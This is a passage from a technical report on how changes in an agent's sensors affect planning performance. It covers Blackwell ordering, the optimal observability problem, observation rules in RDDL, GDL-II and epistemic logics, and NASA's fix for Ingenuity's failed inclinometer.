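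*Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order demanding, and some sensors that seem noisier do not count as garblings. Krishnamurthy (2018), in *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP*, describes a network in which each level receives a distorted version of the signal from the level above. An agent polling a lower level gets a noisier view of the true state, but Blackwell's order may still not rank the two levels. This is because the distortion happens before the polling, so an agent with a reading from the higher level cannot necessarily reproduce a lower-level reading by adding noise. Krishnamurthy compares the best long-run rewards in such cases using a different condition, Lehmann precision, which requires further assumptions, such as that states and readings can be ordered.

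Some breakdowns also count as swaps under this ordering, even though anyone repairing the rover would call them faults. Suppose the rover's receiver always returned its exact position, but now cuts out whenever the motors overheat. The new receiver is not a garbling of the old one, because the chance of "no fix" depends on the motor temperature, which the position readings do not contain. The rover loses its position when the motors overheat, but it can now infer from a missing fix that they are too hot.

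### Average and guaranteed performance

A sensor that works intermittently can improve a robot's average performance without improving its worst case. Suppose the corridor robot's cell sensor returns a reading only half the time, at random. If the robot gets a reading before its first move, it needs 1.5 steps on average. If not, it moves right and may get a reading then. In that case, it needs an average of 2, 1, 3.5 and 3.5 steps from the four starting cells, in order, or 2.5 overall. Since the two cases are equally likely, the average over all runs is 2 steps.

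The intermittent cell sensor therefore has a lower average than the distance sensor's 2.25 steps. But in an unlucky run it returns nothing, and the robot may need four steps, as it would with no sensor. With the distance sensor, the robot always arrives within three steps.

Zhang and Shell (2021) argue in *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred* that a robot that must be certain of reaching a goal needs a plan that works for every reading it might receive, so its coarsest readings limit what it can achieve. Adding an occasional finer reading does not help if the coarse one can still occur in its place. A tester comparing a lost sensor with an intermittent one needs to say whether the score is an average or a worst case.

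### Why finer observations cannot hurt the best policy

The corridor averages never rise as the partition becomes finer. The same is true for any single agent in any environment, as long as only the observation function changes and the agent can choose a new policy.

1. Take the best policy for the coarser sensor, and call it the old policy.
2. Give the agent the finer sensor. It converts each fine reading into the corresponding coarse one, using the function g, and keeps a record of the converted readings.
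3. At every step, the agent does what the old policy would do with that record.
4. The agent now takes the same actions as before with the same probabilities. The transitions are unchanged, so it passes through the same states with the same probabilities, and the rewards are unchanged too. Its expected total reward is therefore exactly what it was with the coarser sensor.
5. This imitation is one of the policies available with the finer sensor. The best available policy must be at least as good.

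For noisy sensors, the agent replaces each reading with a draw from L instead of applying g, and the rest of the argument is the same. It follows that losing a sensor can never improve the best achievable performance.

Performance may stay the same, as it does when the corridor robot goes from detecting its side of the corridor to detecting its cell. The extra detail helps only if it lets the agent choose a better action at some point.

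The argument also assumes that the agent can compute the conversion g. LaValle warns that this may be impractical even when g exists. An agent with limited memory or processing power could be unable to recover its old sensor's readings from a camera's images, even if the images contain all the information needed.

### Where the argument stops holding

A fixed policy written for one sensor may fail with a better one. Suppose the corridor robot has rules for distance readings of 2, 1 and 0, where 0 means it is at the dock. A technician then replaces the sensor with one that returns the cell number. The best achievable performance improves from 2.25 steps to 1.5, but the old rules now get the robot to the dock as intended only from cell 1. In cell 0, the robot reads 0 and acts as if it has docked. In cells 3 and 4, it gets readings that no rule covers.

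If the technician announces the change, a programmer can restore the old performance with one line of code that converts each cell number into its distance from cell 2. The proof assumes this kind of conversion, which a fixed policy does not perform. A fixed policy also does not convert readings after a relabelling, such as the compass's switch to radians, so it can steer the robot into a wall even though no information was lost or gained.

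Extra inputs can mislead a learner. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a system that learns to drive by copying a human. If its camera shows the dashboard, it can see an indicator light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the training data, so the system may learn to brake only when the light is on, and then fail to brake for a pedestrian when it drives by itself. If the dashboard is covered, the system has to learn from the road. A policy that ignores the light is available in both cases, so the proof still holds for the best policy, but training may not find that policy.

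When an environment has several agents, extra information can hurt one of them if the others react to what it knows. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel reproduce an example of this, a card game. Someone draws a card, which is equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 guesses its colour aloud, and then Player 2 guesses. If both guess the same colour, each receives $2. If they differ, the one who is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing.

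When neither player can see the card, Player 2 does best by naming the opposite colour to Player 1, and each wins $6 half the time, for an average of $3. When both see the card first, both name its true colour and receive $2. Player 1 cannot get back to the $3 average by ignoring the card, because Player 2 still knows the colour. Guessing at random would earn Player 1 $2 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $1.

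Player 2's reaction causes the loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel show that extra information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. It can hurt some or all players in games that mix competition with common interest, as this one does. A fleet of rovers may therefore do worse after every rover gets a new sensor, unless the rovers are working as a team towards the same reward.

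Zhang and Shell point out that some tasks require a robot not to learn certain things, for example to protect the privacy of people it tracks. A coarser sensor may then be the only acceptable one. The proof does not cover such tasks because it assumes that reward depends on states and actions, not on what the agent has learned.

### Choosing what to observe

If some sensors are much more useful than others, a designer may want to find the cheapest set that is good enough. Konsta and colleagues formalize this as the optimal observability problem. Given an MDP, a budget B and a threshold τ, the problem asks whether there is an observation function with at most B different observations, not counting the signal for reaching the goal, under which the best policy reaches the goal at an expected cost of at most τ.

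The problem fixes the MDP and searches over observation functions, so any two candidates differ by an observability change. For the corridor with B = 2 and τ = 1.5, the side sensor is a solution. The distance sensor also uses two observations but does not meet the threshold.

Konsta and colleagues prove that the optimal observability problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every MDP, budget and threshold. The proof relies on an earlier result that no algorithm can always decide whether a given POMDP has a policy below a given cost. They turn such a POMDP into an MDP in which every action carries a tag naming one observation. An action with the wrong tag for the current state leads to a trap with infinite cost. A few extra starting states force any successful observation function to match the original, apart from the names of the readings. An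 algorithm for the optimal observability problem could therefore also decide the POMDP question, which is impossible.

The problem becomes decidable if policies may use only the current observation. It is NP-complete if these policies are deterministic, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If the policies may choose at random, the problem is still decidable, using computer memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. In a related version, sensor selection, the designer chooses which locations get a sensor that identifies them, and all other locations look alike.

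For deterministic policies without memory, the smallest number of observations that matches the performance of full observability is the smallest number of different actions an optimal policy for the fully observable MDP can use. Each observation groups the states in which that policy chooses the same action. The corridor needs two observations, because an optimal policy must go left in some states and right in others.

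Konsta and colleagues illustrate sensor selection with a three-by-three grid. The goal is in the bottom right corner, and the agent is equally likely to start in any of the other eight cells. The shortest routes take 4, 3 and 2 steps from the top row, 3, 2 and 1 from the middle row, and 2 and 1 from the remaining two cells. These add up to 18, so an agent that always knows which cell it is in averages 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 steps.

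Two sensors are enough to match this, one in each of the two cells above the goal. The agent goes right when it gets no reading and down when it gets one, so each move brings it closer to the goal. By symmetry, sensors in the two cells to the left of the goal work equally well, with the directions swapped.

No other pair does. With sensors in the middle and right-hand cells of the top row, for instance, the agent cannot tell the cell above the goal, where it should go down, from the cell to the left of the goal, where it should go right. Konsta and colleagues give 2.75 steps for this placement, but an agent with memory can average 2.5. When it starts without a reading, it goes right, down, and right again, unless a sensor identifies its position on the way. The routes from the eight starting cells take 4, 3, 2, 3, 2, 2, 3 and 1 steps, or 20 in total.

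Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues (2026) present faster methods for the decidable versions in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*. Their best method breaks the POMDP into parts to search for promising observation functions. They report improvements of three orders of magnitude in solvable problem size and five in running time. The general problem is still undecidable, but for policies without memory, a designer can now compare sensor layouts on much larger maps.

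### Hard cases

Suppose someone parks a van containing a GPS jammer on the rover's route. The rover gets "no fix", as it would with a broken receiver, but the jammer is an object in the world. If the description already has a fluent for the jammer's position, the observation function can give "no fix" in every state where the rover is near the jammer. The van's arrival then changes the state but not the observation function.

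A tester who leaves jammers out of the description would have to represent the same event by replacing O. So whether an event counts as an observability change depends on what the states include. LaValle handles a signal meter with an unknown response by making the response part of the state, so the robot can reason about it like any other hidden fact. A tester could do the same with the condition of a receiver, including one that may fail during a run.

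It is better to include a jammer in the state, because the agent can drive out of its range and because other rovers nearby will lose their position readings too. If the model instead changed O for the whole town, driving away would not help in the model. For a receiver with a burnt-out circuit that no action can repair, replacing O is simpler and loses nothing.

**Darkness.** If the state description includes the light level, nightfall changes the state but not the camera's observation function O, which covers both day and night. O assigns similar dark images to many of the night states, so the robot can tell fewer states apart after sunset.

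If the light level affects nothing except the camera, a tester can leave it out and use two environments, with separate observation functions for day and night. Going from day to night is then an observability change. If the rover also runs on solar power, its battery charges differently at night, so T differs as well and comparing the two environments no longer isolates the camera's effect.

**A moved camera.** Suppose someone knocks the rover's camera so that it points at the pavement instead of the road ahead. Only O changes, while the town and the rover's motion stay the same. The camera now detects kerbs it used to miss and misses vehicles it used to detect, so the change is a swap. If the camera were instead mounted upside down, each new image would correspond to exactly one old image, and the change would be a relabelling. The best achievable performance would stay the same, but a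 policy trained on upright images might fail completely. If the rover can turn the camera itself, the camera's angle is part of the state and turning it is an action, so this is not an observability change.

**A heavy sensor.** A new sensor can alter the robot's motion through its weight. Suppose the corridor robot exchanges its distance sensor for a heavy one that identifies the cell. Its wheels now slip, and each move succeeds only with probability p. Each cell takes 1/p attempts on average, so the robot needs 1.5/p steps to reach the dock. At p = 2/3, this comes to 2.25, the same as with the distance sensor and reliable wheels. If the wheels slip more often than that, the robot is better off with the worse sensor. (Konsta and colleagues give 3 steps for full observability at p = 2/3 and 4 at p = 1/2, and Zvizdenco and colleagues repeat both figures, but the correct values are 2.25 and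 3.)

This does not contradict the proof, because the exchange changes T as well as O. A comparison of the two robots as wholes has to include how they move as well as what they detect. Zhang and Shell credit Jason O'Kane with an ordering of this kind, in which one robot ranks above another if its sensing and movement together allow it to emulate the other. The heavy robot cannot emulate the light one, because it still carries the sensor's weight when it ignores the sensor's readings.

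A tester can still separate the two effects by adding the weight first, with the new sensor switched off and the old one still working. Any fall in performance at that stage comes from the altered motion. The tester can then replace the old sensor's readings with the new sensor's, with the weight still in place, and this second step is an observability change.

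## Formalisms that can express a change in observability

A POMDP includes an observation function, but researchers can describe a broken sensor without replacing that function by treating the sensor's condition as part of the hidden state. This works for failures that someone has anticipated. To describe other changes, a tester needs a language with separate rules for observation.

### The sensor's status as part of the state

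We can give the rover's GPS receiver a status g, which is either "working" or "failed". A state of the enlarged model is a pair (s, g), where s is a state of the original POMDP.

| Part | In the enlarged model |
|---|---|
| states | every pair (s, g) |
| actions and rewards | as before, since the status does not affect them |
| transitions | T(s, a, s′) × F(g, g′), where F is the probability that the status goes from g to g′ |
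| observations | every reading possible under either status |
| observation function | the original O if g′ is "working", and "no fix" in place of the position if g′ is "failed" |

The receiver's failure is now an ordinary change of state, and the observation function never changes. The enlarged model behaves like the original environment if a tester holds the receiver's status at "working", and like the environment after the failure if the tester holds it at "failed".

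The belief formula now covers the receiver's status as well as the rover's position, so the rover can infer a failure without being told about it. Suppose the receiver fails with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers. While it works, tall buildings cause "no fix" one time in twenty, wherever the rover is. If the rover is certain that its receiver is working and then gets "no fix", the probability of a failure is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or about 17 percent. A second consecutive "no fix" raises it to 81 percent, and a third to 99 percent.

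*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a textbook chapter, mentions models of machines and bridges in which an agent learns about their condition only by choosing to inspect them, and an inspection can miss flaws. A designer could add a similar self-test to the rover's actions.

The drawback is that the designer must list every possible failure in advance and know what each sensor would return under each status. Ten sensors with two statuses each multiply the number of states by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If each sensor can also freeze or develop a bias, there are four statuses and the factor is 4¹⁰, about a million.

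The readings of a sensor that nobody foresaw are not among the model's possible observations, so the model assigns them a probability of zero. The belief formula divides by the probability of the observation, so it is undefined when such a reading arrives.

Listing failures is easier for a tester, who knows which sensor will break. But giving the agent the enlarged model also reveals what may fail. The tester could run the simulator with the enlarged model and give the agent only the original, but then someone has to record how the two differ. A status variable also limits random testing to the listed failures. To generate new changes in observability, a program has to edit the observation function itself, which is easiest if the function consists of separate rules.

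### Observation rules in planning languages

T-SAL's family of languages once had a simple way to hide a fluent. Littman and Younes (2003), in *IPC-4 Probabilistic Planning Track*, extended PDDL for the 2004 International Planning Competition so that designers could mark a fluent as `:unobservable`, which prevented the agent from using it to make decisions. But they left partial observability out of the competition because more planning algorithms could handle complete information, so none of the test domains used the mark.

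The mark would repair the T-SAL workaround in which a fluent called GPS-READING copies the rover's position while the receiver works. A tester would mark the true position as unobservable and leave GPS-READING visible. The description would then include the instruction that previously had to go to the simulator's programmer. The mark either hides a fluent or reveals it exactly, so the tester has to add any noise to GPS-READING. Littman and Younes model noise this way in an example with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening sets a fluent for what the agent hears, with a 15 percent chance of error.

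RDDL, the Relational Dynamic Influence Diagram Language, gives observations their own kind of variable. It came out of the same series of competitions, according to *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025), which dates it to the uncertainty track of 2011. The slides of *RDDL Tutorial ICAPS 2018* (2018) give its first principle as "everything is a fluent", and that includes actions and observations. pyRDDLGym's *RDDL Language Description* explains that a designer declares the domain `partially-observed` and writes a function for each variable. The main lines for the rover's receiver might be:

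```
pvariables {
    rover-at(street)    : { state-fluent, bool, default = false };
    gps-working         : { state-fluent, bool, default = true };
    gps-reading(street) : { observ-fluent, bool };
};
cpfs {
    gps-working' = if (gps-working) then Bernoulli(0.99) else false;
    gps-reading(?s) = if (gps-working') then rover-at'(?s) else false;
};
```

An apostrophe marks a value at the next step. While the receiver works, `gps-reading` is true for the street segment the rover has just reached and false for all others. After the receiver fails, `gps-reading` is false for every segment, which means "no fix". A complete domain would also need rules for how the rover moves.

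These lines use a status variable, but a tester can also edit the observation rule directly. Replacing the last line with `gps-reading(?s) = false;` removes the GPS readings throughout every run and leaves the streets, the motors and the rewards unchanged. RDDL has no built-in notation for such edits, so the tester has to make them outside the language.

RDDL variables are templates, which makes some new sensors easy to add. If the designer has written a rule for the readings of any object of type `thermometer`, they can add another thermometer by listing one more object. Adding a new kind of sensor requires a new variable and a new function.

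*Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* also describes SDL, the Skill Documentation Language, in which programmers can write observation functions in an enhanced form of C++. This is convenient for complicated sensors, but it would be harder for a program that generates random tests to isolate one sensor in C++ code than in a list of RDDL rules.

### Observation rules in games

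General game playing programs receive the rules of an unfamiliar game and must play it without human help. The field's Game Description Language, GDL, originally covered only games with complete information, in which every player immediately learns every move. *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games* (Thielscher, 2010) extended it to GDL-II by adding two keywords, `random` and `sees`. `random` names a player who chooses among its legal moves by chance, which covers dice and shuffled cards. A rule beginning with `sees(R,P)` gives the conditions under which player R receives the information P. Players learn about each other's moves only through `sees` rules.

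In GDL-II, the rules of chess include one rule that lets Black see White's moves and another that lets White see Black's. Deleting both gives the basis of Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which neither player sees the other's moves. The pieces still move the same way, so the deletion is an observability change. For practical play, Thielscher adds an arbiter who tells players when it is their turn and when they have tried an impossible move.

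The rover's receiver needs three rules:

```
next(at(S)) :- arrives(S).
next(gpsWorking) :- true(gpsWorking), not does(random, breakReceiver).
sees(rover, position(S)) :- arrives(S), true(gpsWorking).
```

The helper `arrives(S)` computes the rover's new position from its old one and the latest moves. The random player chooses each of its legal moves with equal probability, so for a failure rate of 1 percent it must have a hundred moves, one of which breaks the receiver. Thielscher models an unfair coin in the same way, with three moves, two of which give tails.

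A player can learn something from not receiving a message. *Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information* (Schiffel and Thielscher, 2014) describes a version of noughts and crosses in which the players cannot see each other's marks. Each player gets a message when it is their turn, so a player who gets none can conclude that it is the opponent's turn. Likewise, a rover that knows the three rules above can conclude that its receiver has failed when it gets no position.

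In Schiffel and Thielscher's formalism, the rules determine what information each player receives, but whether a player has perfect recall depends on how its programmer built it. A tester can therefore apply the same sensor failure to a rover with memory and one without.

### Conditions on what an agent can learn

Some languages describe observation through the agent's knowledge. Lobo, Mendez and Taylor, in *Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*, define one called A_k, which has sensing actions that change what an agent knows but nothing else. In one of their examples, a robot looks into a room. It learns whether the whiteboard is clean if the light is on, and whether it is raining if the curtains are open. The corresponding rule for the rover might be:

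```
readGPS causes to know atDepot if gpsWorking
```

If the robot did not already know the fact it was trying to sense, it also learns whether the condition held. So a rover that takes a reading and still cannot tell whether it is at the depot learns that its receiver has failed.

*REBA* (2015), an architecture for robots, includes fluents that specify when a particular robot can observe particular values. A designer could use one to say that a rover with a working receiver can observe its position except in a tunnel. REBA also distinguishes what a robot senses directly from what it infers. For example, a robot that observes a cup in a particular cell of the map can infer which room the cup is in.

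*An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015) covers agents that can change what other agents observe. In its language, mA+ (later renamed mA*), an agent may be fully aware of an action, partly aware of it, or oblivious to it.

In one example, three agents, A, B and C, are in a room with a locked box that contains a coin. A has the key and wants to find out which side of the coin is up. She wants B, but not C, to know that she has found out. She distracts C, signals to B to look at the box, opens it, and peeks inside. B now knows that A has learned which side is up, but doesn't know which side it is. C still believes that nobody knows which side is up. Distracting C changed what C could observe of the steps that followed, but did not affect the coin or the box.

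A designer could encode the GPS failure in mA+ by treating each position fix as an action by the satellites. The rover would be fully aware of the action if GPS-WORKING is true and oblivious otherwise. Baral and colleagues assume that actions have definite effects, so the receiver would have to fail because of something an agent does, not by chance.

### Gymnasium's observation space

Many experiments with learning agents use no description language. Researchers often write the environment in Python using an interface such as Gymnasium, in which each environment declares an observation space. For cart-pole, the declaration specifies four numbers and their permitted ranges. It fixes the form of the observations, but the environment's code determines how they depend on the state.

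A programmer can simulate a lost sensor by returning a placeholder value, but zero would be ambiguous for the cart's velocity because it also means that the cart is standing still. A new sensor that returns a fifth number does not fit the declared space, so the programmer has to create another environment or reserve a place for the number in advance, which again requires knowing about the sensor. *pyRDDLGym* (2022) describes software that turns RDDL descriptions into environments for Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, so testers can use this kind of interface and still have explicit observation rules.

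### A logic for changing sensors

The languages above can describe what an agent observes before and after a change. *Changing Observations in Epistemic Temporal Logic* (Barrière, Maubert and colleagues, 2018) introduces CTL*KΔ, which adds an operator for the change itself to CTL*K, an established logic of time and knowledge. Computer scientists use such logics for model checking, in which a program determines whether a formula is true of a model of a system.

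A model here consists of a set of states, a relation T giving the possible next states, the basic facts that hold in each state, and an initial state. It has no probabilities or rewards. Each observational power o, or way of observing the system, has an indistinguishability relation ∼ₒ, where s ∼ₒ s′ means that an agent with power o cannot tell s from s′. The model also specifies the agent's initial power. Each relation sorts the states into groups, so each observational power corresponds to one of LaValle's sensor partitions. Barrière and colleagues note that in a version of the logic with observation functions, changing power would mean changing the observation function.

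Formulas combine basic facts, such as "the rover is at the dock", with the following operators.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `A ψ`, `E ψ` | ψ is true in every possible future, or in at least one |
| `X ψ` | ψ is true at the next step |
| `ψ U χ` | χ becomes true at some point, and ψ is true until then |
| `F ψ`, `G ψ` | ψ is true at some point from now on, or at every point |
| `K φ` | the agent knows that φ is true |
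| `Δ^o φ` | φ is true once the agent has switched to power o |

The agent knows φ if φ is true in every history that it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Which histories it can distinguish depends on how it has observed the system at each moment, so Barrière and colleagues keep an observation record, a list of pairs (o, n), each meaning that the agent switched to observation power o at time n. If the rover starts with GPS and a camera and loses its GPS at time 3, the record is (camera, 3).

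Two histories of the same length are indistinguishable under a record if

hᵢ ∼ₒ h′ᵢ for every time i and every power o in use at time i

where hᵢ and h′ᵢ are the states at time i. At time 3, the rover has used both powers, so it has the last GPS reading as well as the camera image. From time 4 it has only the camera. But it still rules out any history that contradicts a GPS reading from time 0, 1, 2 or 3, so it keeps the benefit of what it learned before the failure.

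A model checker does not have to store whole histories. It can keep the set I of states that the agent considers possible, and update it in two ways:

- When the system moves to a new state s′, I becomes T(I) ∩ [s′]ₒ.
- When the agent switches to power o′ in state s, I becomes I ∩ [s]ₒ′.

T(I) is the set of states that the system can reach in one step from a state in I, and [s]ₒ is the set of states that an agent with power o cannot distinguish from s. The update for a move works like the belief formula without probabilities, predicting the possible next states and discarding those that do not match the observation. The update for a switch can only discard states, so the agent forgets nothing when it loses a sensor, but on later moves it may have less information for ruling out states.

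The corridor with a charging dock in the middle shows how much this memory can help. Suppose the robot reads its cell once, and then its sensor fails, so that it can detect only its arrival at the dock. If the reading was cell 3, the set of possible states is {3} both before and after the failure, so the robot goes left and arrives in one step. It also takes the shortest route from each of the other cells, so it averages 1.5 steps, the same as with a permanent cell sensor. Without the initial reading, it would average 2.75 steps.

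A robot without memory could use the reading only for its first move. After that, it could do no better than toss a fair coin at each step. It would take one step from cell 1 or 3 and an expected five steps from cell 0 or 4, for an average of three. It would do worse than a robot that has memory but never had the sensor.

In this corridor, a single reading is enough because the robot only needs to know which side of the dock it is on, and it cannot change sides without reaching the dock. In a town, a rover's last GPS reading would become less useful as the rover drove on.

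Switching sensors can also reveal more than either sensor could alone. Barrière and colleagues show this with a computer system that has two levels of security clearance, o₁ and o₂, and a secret p. A user who keeps either clearance throughout never learns the secret, so this formula is true:

```
(Δ^o₁ AG ¬K p) ∧ (Δ^o₂ AG ¬K p)
```

But the formula `Δ^o₁ EF Δ^o₂ K p` is also true, so a user may learn the secret by starting with o₁ and switching to o₂ at the right moment. In the example run, the user's observations with o₁ leave two possible states, s₄ and s₅. Switching to o₂ lets the user rule out s₄, which leaves only s₅, where p is true.

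The corridor robot can gain in the same way. If the robot detects which side of the dock it is on, and a technician then replaces the side sensor with a distance sensor, the robot can combine the earlier side reading with the new distance reading to work out its cell.

### Expressive power and complexity

Barrière and colleagues prove that CTL*KΔ is strictly more expressive than CTL*K whenever there are at least two observational powers. They compare the security system with an altered version in which clearance o₂ no longer distinguishes s₄ from s₅. The formula `EF Δ^o₂ K p` is true of the original and false of the altered version. If the user has clearance o₁, no CTL*K formula distinguishes the two systems, because CTL*K cannot express what the user would learn with o₂.

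Adding another user who has clearance o₂ throughout does not help. That user can distinguish the two histories one step before they reach s₄ and s₅, and remembers which one occurred, so the alteration makes no difference to them. The alteration matters only to someone who switches to o₂ late, and CTL*K cannot express the switch.

The extra expressive power does not raise the known bounds on the complexity of model checking. For one agent, the problem is in EXPTIME, meaning that a program can solve it in time that grows exponentially with the sizes of the model and the formula. The time grows only in proportion to the number of observational powers. For several agents, the time bound depends on how deeply the formula nests statements about knowledge. For example, "A knows that B knows p" has depth 2. For depth k, the problem is in k-EXPTIME, where the bound is a tower of k exponentials.

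Barrière and colleagues also show how to eliminate the Δ operator. They make one copy of the model for each observational power and add transitions between the copies to represent changes of power. This is the sensor-status construction in another form, and it has a similar drawback. If a robot has ten sensors and any combination of them may fail, there are 1,024 powers and so 1,024 copies. With the best known algorithm for CTL*K, the running time is then exponential in the number of powers. The translation does not contradict the result on expressive power, because it changes the model as well as the formula.

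### Diagnosis after a sensor fails

Engineers call a system diagnosable if a monitor can work out from its observations that a fault has occurred. Bollig expresses this as `G(e → F K P e)`, which means that whenever error e occurs, the monitor will eventually know that it occurred (P means "at some time in the past"). Each of Bollig's monitors can observe a fixed set of facts, so the formula does not cover a failure of the monitor's own sensors.

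Barrière and colleagues use a stricter requirement that allows no delay. The designer chooses two sets of states, c₁ and c₂, that the monitor must always be able to tell apart. They then define fault-tolerant diagnosability, which requires this to remain true after a sensor fails:

```
Δ^all AG( (K c₁ ∨ K c₂) ∧ (p → Δ^rest AG(K c₁ ∨ K c₂)) )
```

1. `Δ^all` gives the monitor its full set of sensors.
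2. `AG` applies what follows to every moment of every possible run.
3. At each of these moments, the monitor must know whether the state is in c₁ or in c₂.
4. The fact p is true when a particular sensor has failed. In that case, `Δ^rest` leaves the monitor with the remaining sensors.
5. From then on, however the run continues, the monitor must still know which of the two sets the state is in.

A designer can check the formula for each sensor in turn, and could nest another such clause inside it to cover a second failure.

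A system may satisfy the formula even though it would fail the basic requirement if the sensor had been missing from the start. Barrière and colleagues explain that the sensor may have supplied crucial information before it failed. In the corridor, let c₁ be cells 0 and 1, and let c₂ be cells 2, 3 and 4. The robot can at first detect only the dock, and the full set of sensors adds the cell sensor. One reading from the cell sensor tells the robot whether it is in c₁ or c₂. If the sensor then fails, the robot still knows, because it cannot move between c₁ and c₂ without detecting the dock. A robot that never had the cell sensor and starts in cell 3 fails the requirement at once, since it cannot rule out cells 0 and 1.

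The guarantee depends on perfect recall. If the monitor loses its memory in a restart after the sensor fails, it is in the same position as one that never had the sensor.

### Announced and silent changes

The formalisms differ in whether the agent can be unaware that its sensors have changed.

| Formalism | Announced change | Silent change |
|---|---|---|
| POMDP with a status variable, RDDL | yes, if the observations include the status | yes, for any status in the model |
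| GDL-II | yes, with a `sees` rule that reports the failure | yes, but the players know that it can happen |
| A_k | yes, with a sensing action that reveals the status | yes, but the agent can be only ignorant, not mistaken |
| mA+ | yes | yes, and the agent may be mistaken |
| CTL*KΔ | yes | no |

In CTL*KΔ, an agent always knows which observational power it has, because it compares only histories with the same observation record. With several agents, each also knows about the others' changes. Barrière and colleagues explain that if one agent could change its observational power secretly, others might have false beliefs about what it knows, but in their logic anything an agent knows must be true.

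The partitions also leave out information that matters in a silent change. A receiver that always returns "no fix" and one that keeps repeating the same position have the same partition, since neither can distinguish any two positions. But the repeated position is harder for the rover to recognise as a failure. A model has to include the readings themselves to represent this difference. A modeller could probably do this in CTL*K by keeping the separate copies of the model and making states in different copies indistinguishable whenever they give the same reading. The agent would then be unsure which copy it was in, and therefore which sensors it had.

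GDL-II does include readings, but every player receives the complete rules at the start of a match. *From rules to runs* (2015) states that a player cannot distinguish two histories in which it made the same moves and received the same information. A receiver can fail without any signal to the rover, but the rover knows from the rules that this might happen. If the rover should not know which sensors it has at the start, the designer can add a hidden opening move in which the random player selects them. Schiffel and Thielscher use such a move for games in which players do not know everything about their opponents.

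In A_k, an agent's knowledge may be incomplete but is never wrong, and only the agent's own actions change the world. A designer could specify that driving over a kerb may break the receiver. After driving over one, the rover would no longer know whether the receiver works, but it could not wrongly believe that it does.

An agent in mA+ can hold such a false belief. If someone disables the receiver while the rover is oblivious, the rover goes on believing that the receiver works. However, Baral and colleagues leave out sensing that corrects false beliefs, so the rover cannot discover its mistake by testing the receiver. A POMDP with a status variable suits this case better, because repeated readings of "no fix" gradually change the rover's belief.

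A change that is both silent and unforeseen requires two descriptions, one that runs the environment and an outdated one that the agent has. A tester can write both in RDDL, for example, but also has to record which one the agent received.

### What a repair of T-SAL would need

These languages suggest how someone could repair T-SAL. The following design is an inference from them, not a proposal by Molineaux and colleagues.

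The missing ninth part of a T-SAL domain would consist of named observation rules. Each rule would specify the agent that receives the reading, the conditions under which it does so, and how the reading depends on the state. In the style of T-SAL's existing actions and events, the rule for GPS might be:

```
(:OBSERVATION GPS-FIX
  :OBSERVER ?AG
  :QUALITIES (?R - ROVER)
  :CONDITIONS ((CONTROLS ?AG ?R) (GPS-WORKING ?R))
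  :READING (LOCATION ?R))
```

Using the `:unobservable` mark from Littman and Younes would be simpler, but the mark would hide the fluent from every agent unless it specified a particular agent.

A tester would also need edits that act on these rules.

| Possible edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| `ADDOBSERVATION` | adds a sensor, including one of a new kind |
| `REMOVEOBSERVATION(GPS-FIX)` | removes the GPS readings and leaves the rover's position in the world |
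| `ADDOBSERVATIONCONDITION(GPS-FIX, (NOT (IN-TUNNEL ?R)))` | stops the readings in tunnels |
| `SETREADING` | changes what the sensor returns, for example by adding a bias |
| `SETREADINGPROBABILITY(GPS-FIX, 0.95)` | makes the sensor miss one reading in twenty |

A sequence of only these edits would not change the states, the dynamics or the score, so a program could recognise an observability change from the list of edits. If the tester kept these edits as a separate group, they could also be the basis for a ninth category of novelty.

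Molineaux and colleagues treat a transformation as a difference between two environments, not as something that happens at a particular time. Removing GPS-FIX would therefore describe a rover that lacks GPS for the whole run. To make the receiver fail halfway through, the tester would keep GPS-FIX and add an event that sets GPS-WORKING to false. The formal definition of a relevant function would also need to change to include functions that affect only what an agent observes.

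If full observability is the default, removing a robot's last observation rule would let it see everything. The description would therefore have to declare the domain partially observable, as in RDDL.

Each edit to an observation rule should specify which agents are told about it and what they are told. "Your GPS has failed" is enough for a rover that has lost its receiver. A rover whose receiver has developed a bias would need the new rule, or at least the size and direction of the error, to correct its readings. If nobody is told, the rover keeps the old description and has to discover the difference from its observations.

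## How sensors come and go in deployed machines

The delivery rover is imaginary, but real machines also lose sensors and sometimes get them back. Parts fail, outsiders interfere with signals, manufacturers stop fitting a component, and bad weather can prevent a working camera from detecting much. Some robots also turn down their own sensors to save power. The cause of a loss affects who learns of it and how much time they have to respond.

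### Hardware failure on Mars

In 2022 the inclinometer stopped working on Ingenuity, a small helicopter that NASA flew on Mars between 2021 and 2024. The instrument's two accelerometers measured the direction of gravity while the helicopter stood on the ground. According to NASA's *Keeping Our Sense of Direction*, Ingenuity's navigation algorithms needed an estimate of the helicopter's tilt before takeoff, but did not use the inclinometer in flight.

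The operators found the inclinometer fault during preflight checks in the Martian winter. Dust and short days had left Ingenuity with so little energy that it shut down every night and cooled to about −80 °C. NASA describes this cold as a risk to the electronics but does not say that it destroyed the sensor.

Ingenuity also had an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which measured acceleration and rotation in flight. The IMU has accelerometers, so it could estimate the helicopter's tilt on the ground, though somewhat less accurately. Engineers had written a software patch for this situation before the helicopter reached Mars. The patch replaces the failed inclinometer's garbage data with readings constructed from the IMU's data. The navigation algorithms receive these readings in the usual form, so they need no changes.

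The patch approximates the kind of conversion used to prove that finer observations cannot hurt the best policy, and the approximation was good enough for takeoff. *Ingenuity makes flight 29 after fixing a dead sensor* (Space Explored, 2022) reports that the next flight lasted over a minute and covered 179 metres. The helicopter later made 43 more flights.

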